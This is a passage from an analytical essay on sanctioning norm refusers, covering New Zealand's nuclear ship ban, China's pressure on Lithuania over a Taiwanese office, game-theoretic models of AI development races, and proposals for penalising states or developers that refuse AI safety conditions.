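Kim Beazley, Australia's defence minister at the time, later said that the Americans were worried about Australia and particularly Japan, and "were not worried about the New Zealanders". He thought the break in military ties was "enough to send a signal into our two systems". The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* quotes him. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, also names Japan as the Americans' main worry.

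The CIA's *Growth and Manipulation of Antinuclear Sentiment in East Asia* (1986) assessed how likely other countries were to follow New Zealand. The agency expected Australia's Labor leaders to keep admitting American ships for the next year or two, but warned that the party's left wing could force them to restrict visits and close joint US-Australian military facilities if it gained a majority. In Japan, the Socialist and Communist parties had already proposed copying New Zealand, but the CIA thought they had little chance of changing the government's policy.

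Neither government changed course. Australia welcomed the Buchanan in March 1985, weeks after New Zealand had turned it away. It also led the drafting of the South Pacific nuclear-free zone treaty, which banned nuclear tests, nuclear waste dumping and the stationing of nuclear weapons but let each state decide whether to allow ship visits. According to the CIA, Prime Minister Bob Hawke did this partly to prevent a stricter treaty. The Australian public was less settled. In a December 1985 poll, 53 percent supported visits by nuclear-powered American warships, slightly fewer than in an earlier poll, and parties that campaigned only against nuclear weapons were gaining votes.

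Japan's government had promised not to let nuclear weapons into the country, so it had to explain why it admitted American ships. Ministers told parliament that the United States had to consult Japan before bringing such weapons in, and since it had not done so, they assumed there were none. Few Japanese believed this. In a November 1984 poll, only 19 percent thought the United States respected Japan's non-nuclear principles. But the answer let the government keep both its promise and its alliance. Omang (1985) reported in *U.S. May End Treaty, New Zealand Is Warned* that other allies with similar bans also admitted American ships without asking what they carried.

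Denmark was one of them until April 1988, when opposition parties passed a resolution requiring the government to remind visiting warships that Denmark did not allow nuclear weapons in its ports. The American and British governments objected, and Prime Minister Poul Schlüter called an election for May. His next government settled on a general notice to other countries instead of a message to each ship, and the visits continued.

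Three years after New Zealand was punished, a majority of the Danish parliament still moved towards a similar policy. The punishment may have made the American warnings more believable, and so helped Schlüter to find a compromise. But the United States and Britain were also pressing Denmark directly, so we can't tell from this episode how much New Zealand's example contributed.

China adopted a similar policy after New Zealand's refusal and turned French warships away from Qingdao in January 1986. A Chinese minister denied that New Zealand had influenced the decision. China was not an American ally and had no security guarantee to lose, though the CIA reported that Chinese officers worried about losing access to American military technology.

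### Would the allies have followed anyway?

The ban did not spread to other American allies. A few years later, the Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand* stated that every other ally gave American ships access to its ports. The sanction can explain only part of this, because Australia and Japan were admitting the ships before New Zealand refused them and had strong reasons to continue. Japan relied on American forces for protection against the Soviet Union, and Australia's leaders were committed to the alliance. Both could also respond to public feeling without a ban. Australia had the regional treaty, and Japan could avoid asking whether the ships carried nuclear weapons.

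If the United States had done nothing, Australia and Japan would probably still have admitted the ships, at least for a time. But their governments would have had a weaker answer to opponents who claimed that a country could refuse the ships and keep its alliance. Shultz had this effect in mind when he wrote of reinforcing friendly governments. Beazley's account supports it, but he was one of the ministers who favoured the alliance, so his account is weaker evidence about those who wanted a ban. The sanction may therefore have worked less by frightening governments than by helping those that already wanted to comply. The United States gave up little by imposing it, so even a small effect would have justified it.

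New Zealand, meanwhile, passed the ban into law in 1987. The quarrel may have strengthened its resistance. The CIA reported that many Labour Party members who had never been anti-American now saw the United States as an opponent. Even after the first cuts in military ties, 69 percent of New Zealanders polled in March 1985 believed the United States would help if someone attacked them. The United States did not suspend its security guarantee until more than a year later. The opposition National Party had said it would repeal the ban, but it had accepted it by 1990.

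The United States eventually restored most of the relationship even though New Zealand did not give way. In the leaked U.S. Embassy Wellington *Cable 05WELLINGTON157* (2005), American diplomats argued that Japan and Australia had spent political capital on admitting American ships, and that rewarding New Zealand would undercut them. This is the reassurance argument, since neither ally was threatening to refuse. The United States and New Zealand nonetheless signed a declaration of partnership in 2010, and in 2012 the United States lifted its ban on New Zealand warships at its bases, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections.

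No ally responded by banning American ships. By then there was much less to refuse, because President George H. W. Bush had ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships in 1991. Cronic notes in *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* that Prime Minister John Key approved an American destroyer's visit to New Zealand in 2016. The law let him rely on his own government's advice, so the US Navy did not have to declare whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. Both countries kept their rules, which is easier when the dispute matters less.

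### The name on an office in Vilnius

Governments that do not recognise Taiwan usually let it open an unofficial embassy named after its capital, Taipei. In November 2021 Lithuania, a country of 2.9 million people, let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office". China downgraded diplomatic relations with Lithuania and restricted imports from it. *Lithuania reportedly seeks Taiwan island office renaming*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, calls these measures lawful and accuses Lithuania of breaking commitments it made when the two countries established relations. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, maintains that the office's name does not challenge the one-China policy.

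Lithuania's direct losses were limited. The European Commission, citing Chinese customs figures, said Lithuanian exports to China fell by 80 percent in the first ten months of 2022 compared with a year earlier. China had bought only about 1 percent of Lithuania's exports before the dispute, so a fall of that size would reduce total exports by about 0.8 percent.

The threat to Lithuania's role as a supplier was more serious. In December 2021 Reuters reported that China had asked Continental, a German car parts maker, to stop using components made in Lithuania. The Chinese foreign ministry denied pressing multinational companies to do so. Such pressure could make a small state's losses much larger than its own trade with China, and could lead foreign companies to lobby its government. German firms with factories in Lithuania did warn that they might have to close them. But the pressure also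 harmed companies in countries that had not refused anything, which gave their governments a reason to take Lithuania's side.

### Help from outside

The European Union runs trade policy for all its members, so it took up the dispute. It complained to the World Trade Organization in January 2022 and obtained a panel to hear the case a year later. It suspended the case in January 2024, and the panel's authority lapsed a year after that without a ruling. The European Commission also approved €130 million in Lithuanian state loans for affected companies.

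In 2023 the EU adopted its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows it to retaliate when a foreign state uses trade or investment to force a member to change policy. China's treatment of Lithuania gave supporters a timely example, but the Commission had been planning such a law since before the Taiwanese office in Vilnius opened.

The United States also provided a $600 million export credit and sped up permits for Lithuanian farm products, according to Dovilė Šakalienė, a former Lithuanian defence minister, whose account appears in Kurier Wileński's *Litwa powinna doczekać się inwestycji ze strony Tajwanu* (2026). Taiwan announced a $200 million investment fund for the region and a $1 billion credit programme, but The Standard's *Lithuania threatens to revoke Taiwan office status to mend China ties* reports that these fell short of what Lithuanian officials had expected.

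This support probably helped Lithuania hold out, but Lithuania had so little direct trade at stake that it might have managed without most of the help. New Zealand resisted for longer without comparable support, since the United States had not restricted its trade.

### Lithuania begins to move

Lithuania's resistance weakened after a government led by Social Democrats took office in late 2024 and promised to restore relations with China. In February 2026 the prime minister, Inga Ruginienė, called the 2021 decision a mistake. "I think Lithuania really jumped in front of a train and lost," she said in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *China open to talks with Lithuania after apparent change in Taiwan stance*. Nausėda had himself criticised the name in 2021, but *Vilnius seeks to harness Taiwan potential* (Khan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the country was not prepared "to kneel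 and say that we made a mistake".

On 24 September 2026 Lithuanian officials asked Taiwan to rename the office by 1 October. In return, they offered an investment agreement and talks on avoiding double taxation (Daily Baltic, *Lithuanian ministry urges Taiwan to rename Vilnius office*, 2026). Taiwan refused. In November Nausėda and the new prime minister, Mindaugas Sinkevičius, raised the possibility of acting without Taiwan's consent. By 1 December the old name was still in place and talks with China were continuing. Nausėda's foreign policy adviser said that Lithuania wanted to change the name and keep the office, and that it was correcting its own error, not obeying China (Daily Baltic, *Lithuania says Taiwan office can stay under a new name*, 2026).

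China's pressure is one reason for the shift, along with the change of government and disappointment with Taiwanese investment. Lithuania resisted for five years and then partly retreated, which is a poor result for a sanction meant to change its conduct quickly. The episode could still be a useful warning to other governments that outside help may run out before the sanctioner loses patience. Ingrida Šimonytė, who was prime minister when the office opened, warns in Daily Baltic's *Šimonytė says Taiwan office dispute brings Lithuania no benefit* (2026) that a country that looks easy to pressure may invite more pressure.

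### Did other states avoid the name?

No country appears to have copied Lithuania. According to tv3.lt's *Nausėda dėl Taivaniečių atstovybės pavadinimo*, Nausėda says that among states that don't recognise Taiwan, only Lithuania and Somaliland host an office with this kind of name. Somaliland's office opened in 2020, before Lithuania's, and few governments recognise Somaliland as a state.

That is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks, because hardly any country had used the name before China punished Lithuania. Australia, Britain and the United States had long used "Taipei", and most governments had no plans to change. If only one or two states were likely to follow Lithuania, the sanction could not have deterred more than that.

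Estonia is a more informative bystander because it was considering a new office. In 2023 its government said that it would allow one under the usual name, "Taipei". Lithuania's punishment may have deterred it from choosing another name, but the usual one also fitted its existing policy towards China. Estonia and Latvia had left China's forum with central and eastern European states in 2022, as Lithuania had done in 2021. China's closeness to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine had given them another reason to leave. Lithuania's punishment evidently did not make its neighbours obey China in general, although they avoided the particular step that had provoked it.

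### When resistance spreads

New Zealand and Lithuania show that a target can resist while others keep complying. The others may have more to lose than the target, as the states that depended on the United States did in the nuclear cases.

Shultz relied on this difference in his memo, expecting the signal to matter most to countries that found defence cooperation with the United States more essential than New Zealand did. China has similar leverage over larger traders such as Germany, which sent about 7.5 percent of its exports there in 2021, compared with Lithuania's 1 percent. An unusually well insulated small refuser is therefore a poor guide to how others will behave. If the bystanders are even better insulated than the target, the sanction will deter few of them.

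Outside help can remove the difference. Suppose that refusing is worth 5 to a dependent state and that sanctions would cost it 12. If outsiders would cover a share c of that loss, it refuses once

12 × (1 − c) < 5,

which means once they cover more than about 58 percent. What counts is the help the bystander expects for itself. Outsiders could repay the first refuser in full, but if the bystander sees only a one-in-four chance of the same treatment, it still expects to lose 9 and complies. A rescue arranged for one favoured state may do little to encourage others, especially if the money falls short, as Taiwan's did. A standing commitment such as the EU's instrument is more dangerous to the sanctioner because every member can expect to use it.

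How much help outsiders offer depends partly on whether they accept the norm and the way the sanctioner enforces it. The United States punished New Zealand by withdrawing military benefits it had provided, and its other allies had treaties with it too. No group of states organised to compensate New Zealand, though many New Zealanders thought the treatment unfair. In Lithuania's case, European governments largely accepted China's position on Taiwan's status but objected to economic pressure on an EU member. They supported Lithuania while keeping the name "Taipei" on Taiwan's offices in their own countries. China thus kept most European states compliant on the name but gave them a reason to prepare against its next sanction.

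## What do models of AI races say about punishing unsafe developers?

An AI developer that skips safety work saves time and money, so it might overtake its rivals, which New Zealand and Lithuania did not do by refusing. A rival that stays safe could then lose the market. Since 2019 the computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors have built mathematical models of such races, and in 2026 economists added models of slowed or paused development. These models can show what determines whether punishment works, but their thresholds are not forecasts, because none of the models uses data on how real developers behave.

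### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W steps. A safe developer pays a cost c at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1, so it finishes in W/s steps. The first to finish wins a prize B, which is shared if developers tie. Developers also divide a small profit at each step. An unsafe developer has a probability p_r of losing all its earnings in a disaster.

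In a short race the prize is so large that the cost and the small profits hardly matter. Choose units so that two safe developers earn an average of 1 each per step. Two unsafe developers then earn s(1 − p_r) each, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. An unsafe developer racing a safe one earns twice that, since it takes the whole prize. For s = 1.5, the earnings are:

| Risk of disaster (p_r) | Each of two safe developers | Each of two unsafe developers | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
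|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 |

Developers as a group do better by being safe when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here. To find out whether they will be safe, Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its earnings with another's, and it is more likely to copy the other developer if that developer has earned more. Safe conduct tends to spread if it earns more than unsafe conduct against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p_r to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78.

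These two thresholds divide races into three regions. Above 0.78, developers become safe without regulation. Below 0.33, they become unsafe and earn more as a result. Between the two, unsafe conduct spreads even though everyone would earn more if all were safe, so punishment could make developers better off only in this region.

The middle region contains two different games. At a risk of 0.6, a developer with a safe rival earns 1.2 by being unsafe and 1 by being safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so only a penalty or a reward can make safety the better choice. Above a risk of 0.67, a developer with a safe rival does better by being safe too, and developers are unsafe only because they distrust each other. At 0.7, a developer should be safe if it thinks its rival is more than 82 percent likely to be safe. A sanction could then work just by convincing developers that their rivals will be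 safe.

Matching a rival's unsafe conduct does not help in a short race. Han and colleagues tested a developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. It fared no better against unsafe rivals than a developer that was always safe, because the rival takes a lead before it reacts and keeps that lead. In a very long race, the profit at each step matters more than the prize at the end. The problem can then reverse, with safe conduct spreading where taking risks would have been better for the group.

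The 0.33 threshold is based only on what developers earn. Han and colleagues report that it doesn't change when a disaster also hurts the other developers in the race, but they do not count harm to the public. Suppose each disaster does 3.5 units of harm to outsiders, on the scale of the table. An unsafe developer then adds an average of 1.5(1 − p_r) − 3.5p_r per step, which is below 1 when p_r is above 0.1. Much of the region in which risk-taking looks beneficial would disappear.

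### Slowing an unsafe rival

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added developers that punish. A punisher always develops safely, but if its rival was unsafe in the previous step, it reduces the rival's speed by s_β and its own by s_α. It might punish by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate.

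Suppose that each punishment slows both sides equally, in a race of 100 steps with s = 1.5. By the paper's formula, punishers tend to displace unsafe developers when the risk of disaster is above these levels:

| Speed that each side loses | Risk above which punishers prevail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 |

In the last row, neither side can advance, so nobody wins the prize, and punishment works throughout the middle region. In the public goods experiments, punishment raised both contributions and earnings only if the target lost about three times what the punisher spent. A race is different because a safe developer facing an unsafe one was going to lose anyway, so it gives up very little by stopping both.

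A small refuser would probably not win the race. Developers that punished it would slow themselves down to stop a rival that was no threat to them, and they would lose ground to larger competitors that carried on at full speed.

Even where punishers prevail, they don't stay dominant. Once everyone is safe, safe developers that never punish earn as much as punishers do, so the population can drift towards them, a problem known as second-order free riding. Unsafe developers then beat the non-punishers, punishers beat the unsafe developers, and the cycle starts again.

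Punishment can also be too effective. If it cuts the rival's speed by 1, to 0.5, and the punisher's by only 0.3, to 0.7, the punisher finishes after about 142 steps. The rival would have needed 198, so the punisher wins the whole prize. The punisher has the advantage over an unsafe rival however low the risk of disaster is. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers would have earned 1.2 each, but two punishers earn 1 each. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, although it would be worth accepting if disasters harmed the public enough.

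In this example, a safe firm also has a commercial reason to accuse its rival. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a firm may slow a competitor for bad reasons, but the punishers in their model act only against unsafe developers. Bystanders in a real industry could not be sure that the punished firm had been unsafe. They might think the punishers were trying to take its customers, especially if the punishers were large and the target was small.

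### Rewards instead of punishments

The same paper considers developers that reward safe rivals, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. A rewarder raises a safe partner's speed by s_β and loses s_α of its own. Rewarders tend to displace unsafe developers when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α) / (3s).

If the partner gains 3 and the rewarder loses 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. If the partner gains only as much as the rewarder loses, it stays at 0.78. A reward therefore has to help the recipient more than it sets the giver back, while a punishment can work even if the punisher loses as much as the target.

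Safe developers that accept rewards but never give any earn more than rewarders, so rewarders remain rare. Rewarders still help because they displace unsafe developers before giving way to ordinary safe ones. With a gain of 3, a loss of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.75, unsafe conduct was less common under rewards than under punishment. In most of the middle region, however, punishment worked at least as well as rewards.

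Rewards did not suppress risk-taking where the risk was low. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high. A coalition could reward members that comply by sharing safety research or computing power with them. A refuser would miss out on these benefits, and the coalition would not have to show that the refuser deserved punishment.

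### Punishing only broken promises

A group that doesn't know the level of risk can also let developers choose whether to commit to safety. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two developers who can agree before a race that both will be safe. A developer that breaks the agreement can be slowed down, but one that openly declines to make it is free to be unsafe.

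The model has five types of developer. The first promises to develop safely, keeps its promise and punishes a partner that breaks its own. The second also keeps its promise but leaves punishment to others. The third makes the promise and breaks it. The fourth and fifth never promise, but the fourth develops safely anyway, while the fifth does not. The first two types develop safely only if their partner has also promised.

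This last rule explains most of the result. At a risk of 0.6, two developers that promise to be safe and keep their word earn 1 each. If one of them meets an openly unsafe refuser, both act unsafely and earn 0.6 each. A refuser among promise-keepers therefore earns less than they earn from each other, even though nobody punishes it. At a risk of 0.2, two promise-keepers still earn 1 each, but a promise-keeper and a refuser earn 1.2 each, so open refusal spreads, which is better for the group. Developers therefore end up safe at the higher risk and unsafe at the lower one, as the group should want, without a regulator that knows the risk.

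Punishment is still necessary, because a cheat that promises and then races ahead could earn a payoff of 1.2 against a partner that trusted it. If punishment hurts the punisher too much, some cheats survive. Han and colleagues found similar results when an outside institution did the punishing, though they did not count what the institution would spend.

This is a reason to leave alone a small actor that refuses a safety norm and to focus punishment on members that break their word. The argument is much weaker in a group of twenty than in a pair, because nineteen developers would have to drop their safety work over one small firm's refusal. Han and colleagues say that safety outcomes were similar in a variant where committed developers stay safe regardless of what others do, but their explanation of why refusers lose ground relies on punishers becoming unsafe too. A refuser could take the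 whole prize if the others did not respond this way.

### Who copies whom

In these models every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in networks instead. Each developer races only its neighbours, adds up its earnings from those races, and sometimes copies a neighbour that has earned more. Arranging developers in a grid, with four neighbours each, changed little. In networks where a few developers had many links and most had few, unsafe conduct became less common in the middle region of short races.

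Well-connected developers, or hubs, made short races safer in Cimpeanu and colleagues' model. The hubs tended to be safe, and others copied them because their total earnings were high. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the improvement almost vanished. They also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In short races, converting the hubs made many others safe, while converting moderately connected developers had less effect. In long races, making just the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where more risk-taking would have been better.

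The networks contain no punishers, so they don't test sanctions. They do suggest that a small refuser with few links would have little influence, because few developers could copy it and its total earnings would be too low to attract them. If so, getting one major developer to comply does more to sustain a norm than punishing a minor one. But this result assumes that developers copy whoever earns most, and a small firm's refusal could also spread by convincing larger firms that the rule isn't enforced.

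In the models described so far, no developer sees another punished and concludes that it would be next. The models therefore leave out general deterrence, and they can't show whether a large firm would take a small firm's punishment as a warning or dismiss it as irrelevant. Punishment reduces unsafe conduct in these models because the target earns less, so fewer developers copy it. This resembles reassurance, in that refusal stops looking profitable. Punishers also follow a fixed rule, so there is no doubt about whether they will carry out a threat. And since developers race in pairs, no coalition has to agree on a sanction or divide its cost.

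### When two firms can hold each other back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that look ahead. Each can change its development speed, between 0 and 1, at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate, β, with its rival's.

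The firms can race at full speed forever, or keep pace with safety and run no risk. Capability grows faster under racing than under pacing, by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth the risk and no threat can sustain permanent pacing. When it is above (1 − g)α, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between these two rates, racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, because a firm paces if it expects the other to respond by pacing and races if it expects the other to race regardless.

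Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and suppose the disaster rate is constant once the firms are ahead of safety. The two cut-offs are then 0.5 and 1. With future profits discounted at a rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the following values, relative to a firm's current profit:

| Disaster rate | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Longest delay in detection that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
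| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

The last column shows how long a delay in detection pacing can survive. A firm may keep a new model to itself before releasing it, and until then its rival can't tell that it has sped up. In the middle rows, the threat that the rival will race forever once it finds out sustains pacing. The longer the rival takes to find out, the larger the cheat's lead by then. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to raise its capability by 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, pacing survives a delay of 0.61, a little over half the average time to a disaster, but at a rate of 0.6 it survives almost no delay.

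Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay. Firms could then restrain each other at lower risk without a government to punish them. But the firms weigh only their own lost profits, so they may race at a risk the public would not accept. They could also renegotiate after a breach instead of carrying out the threat to race for ever.

When each firm can see the other's progress immediately, the model allows a more forgiving arrangement. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader, if it is not too far ahead of safety, waits and then keeps pace with it. The lagging firm can keep racing because only the more capable firm's position creates risk. A small developer well behind the leaders could therefore refuse to slow down without adding to the danger, and punishing it would make sense only as it got close to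 them. However, the model includes only two firms, so it leaves out any third firm that might treat the refusal as a reason to speed up.

### A fine that keeps members out

The two firms in that model cannot leave the game, but members of a safety agreement can quit or never join. A heavy fine for cheating may therefore discourage honest developers from joining or staying if they fear that inspectors will fine them by mistake. Suppose membership is worth 5 to a developer and keeping the safety condition costs it 2. Secretly breaking the condition makes a member 4 better off. Inspectors fine a cheat with probability 0.5 and an honest member with probability 0.1.

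Cheating raises the chance of a fine by 0.4, so the fine must be above 4/0.4 = 10 to deter it. An honest member gains 5 − 2 = 3 from belonging, less a tenth of the fine on average, so it will stay only if the fine is below 30. Any fine between 10 and 30 meets both conditions. Changing one assumption at a time moves the limits:

| Change | Fine must be above | Fine must be below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 |
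| Inspectors catch a cheat with probability 0.25 | 27 | 30 |
| Inspectors catch a cheat with probability 0.15 | 80 | 30 |
| Inspectors fine an honest member with probability 0.02 | 8.3 | 150 |
| Others leave and membership is worth only 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Outsiders face a sanction that costs them 2 | 10 | 50 |

No fine works in the third and fifth rows. A group that responds to weak inspection by raising the fine can lose members without reducing cheating, so it should improve inspection first. The last row shows that sanctioning refusers can be useful even if it doesn't change their minds. The sanction makes it worse to be outside the group, so the group can impose larger fines on its own members without driving them away. This works only if members expect to face the same sanction if they leave.

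Better inspection costs money, which creates a similar trade-off. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause their most advanced AI work. In its example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, but only 1 if the other finds out in time and resumes its own programme. A 32 percent chance of being caught is then enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2) is just under 2.5.

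At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up in secret, so monitoring has to find a violation at an average rate of at least 0.032 a month. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, which in the example covers the cost of monitoring at a rate of up to 0.056. But computing power keeps growing during the pause. After 24 months, the weaker country could catch up in 5.7 months, and the required rate would be 0.067. The required rate passes 0.056 after 18.9 months, when monitoring starts to cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the countries from agreeing at all.

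A weak rival is easier to deter because it needs longer to catch up. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This favours including small developers in an agreement, since they need less monitoring. But Gan's payoffs are invented, so the dates in his example can't be used to estimate how long a real pause would last. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

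A group can escape these trade-offs by asking for less. If keeping the safety condition lowered a developer's payoff by only 0.2 and cheating raised it by only 0.4, any fine above 1 would deter cheating in the starting case. Nearly everyone would join and comply, but hardly anyone would be doing more than before. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this problem with research on international agreements. Other scholars had found that states mostly comply with treaties even with little enforcement, and had concluded that better management, not punishment, would extend cooperation. Downs and colleagues accepted most of the evidence but rejected the conclusion. They argued that compliance is often high because states choose treaty terms that require little more than they would have done anyway.

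The same caution applies when a safety agreement survives a small developer's refusal. If the coalition spares the refuser and the other nineteen keep complying, the norm may be robust, or it may require so little that nobody has a reason to break it. If the coalition punishes the refuser instead, the others' continued compliance may have nothing to do with the sanction. To tell these cases apart, the coalition would need to know how much safety work the nineteen would have done with no agreement.

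## What could be done to a state or developer that refuses a common AI safety condition?

Most proposals for penalising refusers rely on trade. Other states could shut a refuser's AI products out of their markets, or stop selling it the chips that large models need. A milder approach is to publish ratings and let customers and suppliers react. The European Union can already fine developers and restrict their models, but the companies that turned down its voluntary code seem to have lost little by doing so.

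### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. It would check that a state had adopted minimum safety rules for civilian AI and could enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states. If a small developer refused the rules, its own government would be responsible for dealing with it, because that government has legal authority over it. If the government did not enforce the rules, all the country's AI companies could lose foreign customers, including those that had complied. They would then have a strong reason to press the government to act, as local bankers did in states on the money-laundering list.

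Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines but does not punish them. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines if the country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have related policies. But software is harder to control than physical goods, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. Customers can reach a foreign model online, and a manufacturer may not know which models its suppliers used.

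If the refusing state were small, certified states would lose only a few products by banning its exports. Tracing the AI in everyone's supply chains would probably cost more, and companies would have to do it whether or not any state refused. Poorer states could ask the new organization to monitor companies for them, which would make joining cheaper.

The largest markets would have to join the ban and keep enforcing it. To discourage members from leaving enforcement to others, Trager and colleagues suggest making it a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified state would lose its own certificate.

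How well this works depends on the size of the refuser. Suppose one of twenty states refuses, and trade with each ordinary state is worth 0.5 to every other. A member that enforces the ban loses its trade with the refuser and with any members that have sided with it. A member that sides with the refuser loses its trade with all the members still enforcing the ban. Trade with a small refuser is worth 0.5, and trade with a large one is worth 6:

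| Fellow members siding with the refuser (out of 18) | Loss from enforcing against a small refuser | Loss from enforcing against a large refuser | Loss from siding with the refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

A member does better to enforce the ban against the small refuser until half of its fellow members have broken it, but four defections are enough to end the ban against the large one. Trager and colleagues also warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that leaves enforcement voluntary or ends the agreement.

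Using the ban on a small state would show bystanders that customs officers could apply it and that members followed their own rule. It would show less about the members' resolve, because each would be enforcing the ban to protect its own certificate. A state with a very large market could reasonably conclude that the ban would collapse if anyone tried to use it against that state.

### Withholding chips

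The same certificate could govern exports. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, members would sell advanced chips and other AI inputs only to certified states. Chip makers would lose some sales, though not many if the refuser was small. Few companies can make such chips, so the coalition would need cooperation from only the few governments that oversee them, but it would also need to watch resellers everywhere else. Existing export-control groups, such as those for missile technology and chemical weapons, have a "no undercut" policy, which stops members from selling to a buyer that another member has turned away.

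A coalition government can also use chip controls against a developer in its own country. Trager and colleagues propose that governments license developers that use more than a set amount of computing power, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. A small firm that refused the safety condition would then lose access to large-scale computing, even if its country faced no embargo.

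Most small developers rent their computing power, so they would see that their own suppliers could cut them off too. A company with its own data centres would feel less threatened, and a state with its own chip factories would feel even less so. But denying chips also holds back a refuser that never gives in, which would reassure members that comply only if nobody overtakes them by refusing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has proposed a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe applications. Members would not trust one another, so the plan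 relies heavily on verification.

Members of this coalition would give up far more than chip sales, because they would be holding back their own developers. An outside state with enough chips could eventually overtake them all. The coalition would therefore have to keep chips from refusers, shut out their AI products and hold harsher measures in reserve. If it cut off a small state, bystanders would learn mainly that the United States and China were still working together, which might matter more to them than what happened to the target. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

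### A rating for customers to act on

Shlomit Wagman led the risk group of FATF, the body that publishes the money-laundering lists. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), she argues that AI needs a similar system. Independent panels of government and company members would assess whether states and developers were meeting agreed safety criteria. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, while the rest would face "escalating costs". She thinks that an understanding between the United States and China is essential, but that only a broader coalition such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

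Her design has two advantages over FATF's lists. The panels would judge results instead of prescribing technical procedures, which would make it harder for a state to satisfy them by passing a law it never applied. They would also assess companies individually, so a coalition could penalise one small developer without penalising other developers in the same country.

It is less clear who would impose the penalties. Banks avoid listed states to protect themselves, but a business that uses a cheap model from a badly rated developer may save money at no risk to itself. Governments could discourage customers from using such a model by making them liable for harm it causes, or by refusing to buy from companies that use it. Trager and colleagues also want new liability rules, but for developers that release models irresponsibly.

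Wagman does not say how high the penalties should be or how fast they should rise, so bystanders would have to infer this from the first cases. That makes a small refuser a risky first case, because it might prosper despite a bad rating. Settling the penalties before publishing any ratings would be safer.

### What the AI powers had agreed by the end of 2026

The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties, so if one of its six signatories missed the 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor, the other five would have no agreed response. They could criticise that signatory in public, but observers might doubt their motives because they compete with it.

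Governments have not gone much further. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to join a declaration on military AI, and the states that did join had no practical way to penalize them for refusing. A declaration is also a poor basis for sanctions, because a state that hasn't joined has broken no promise and may not be doing anything the signatories have given up.

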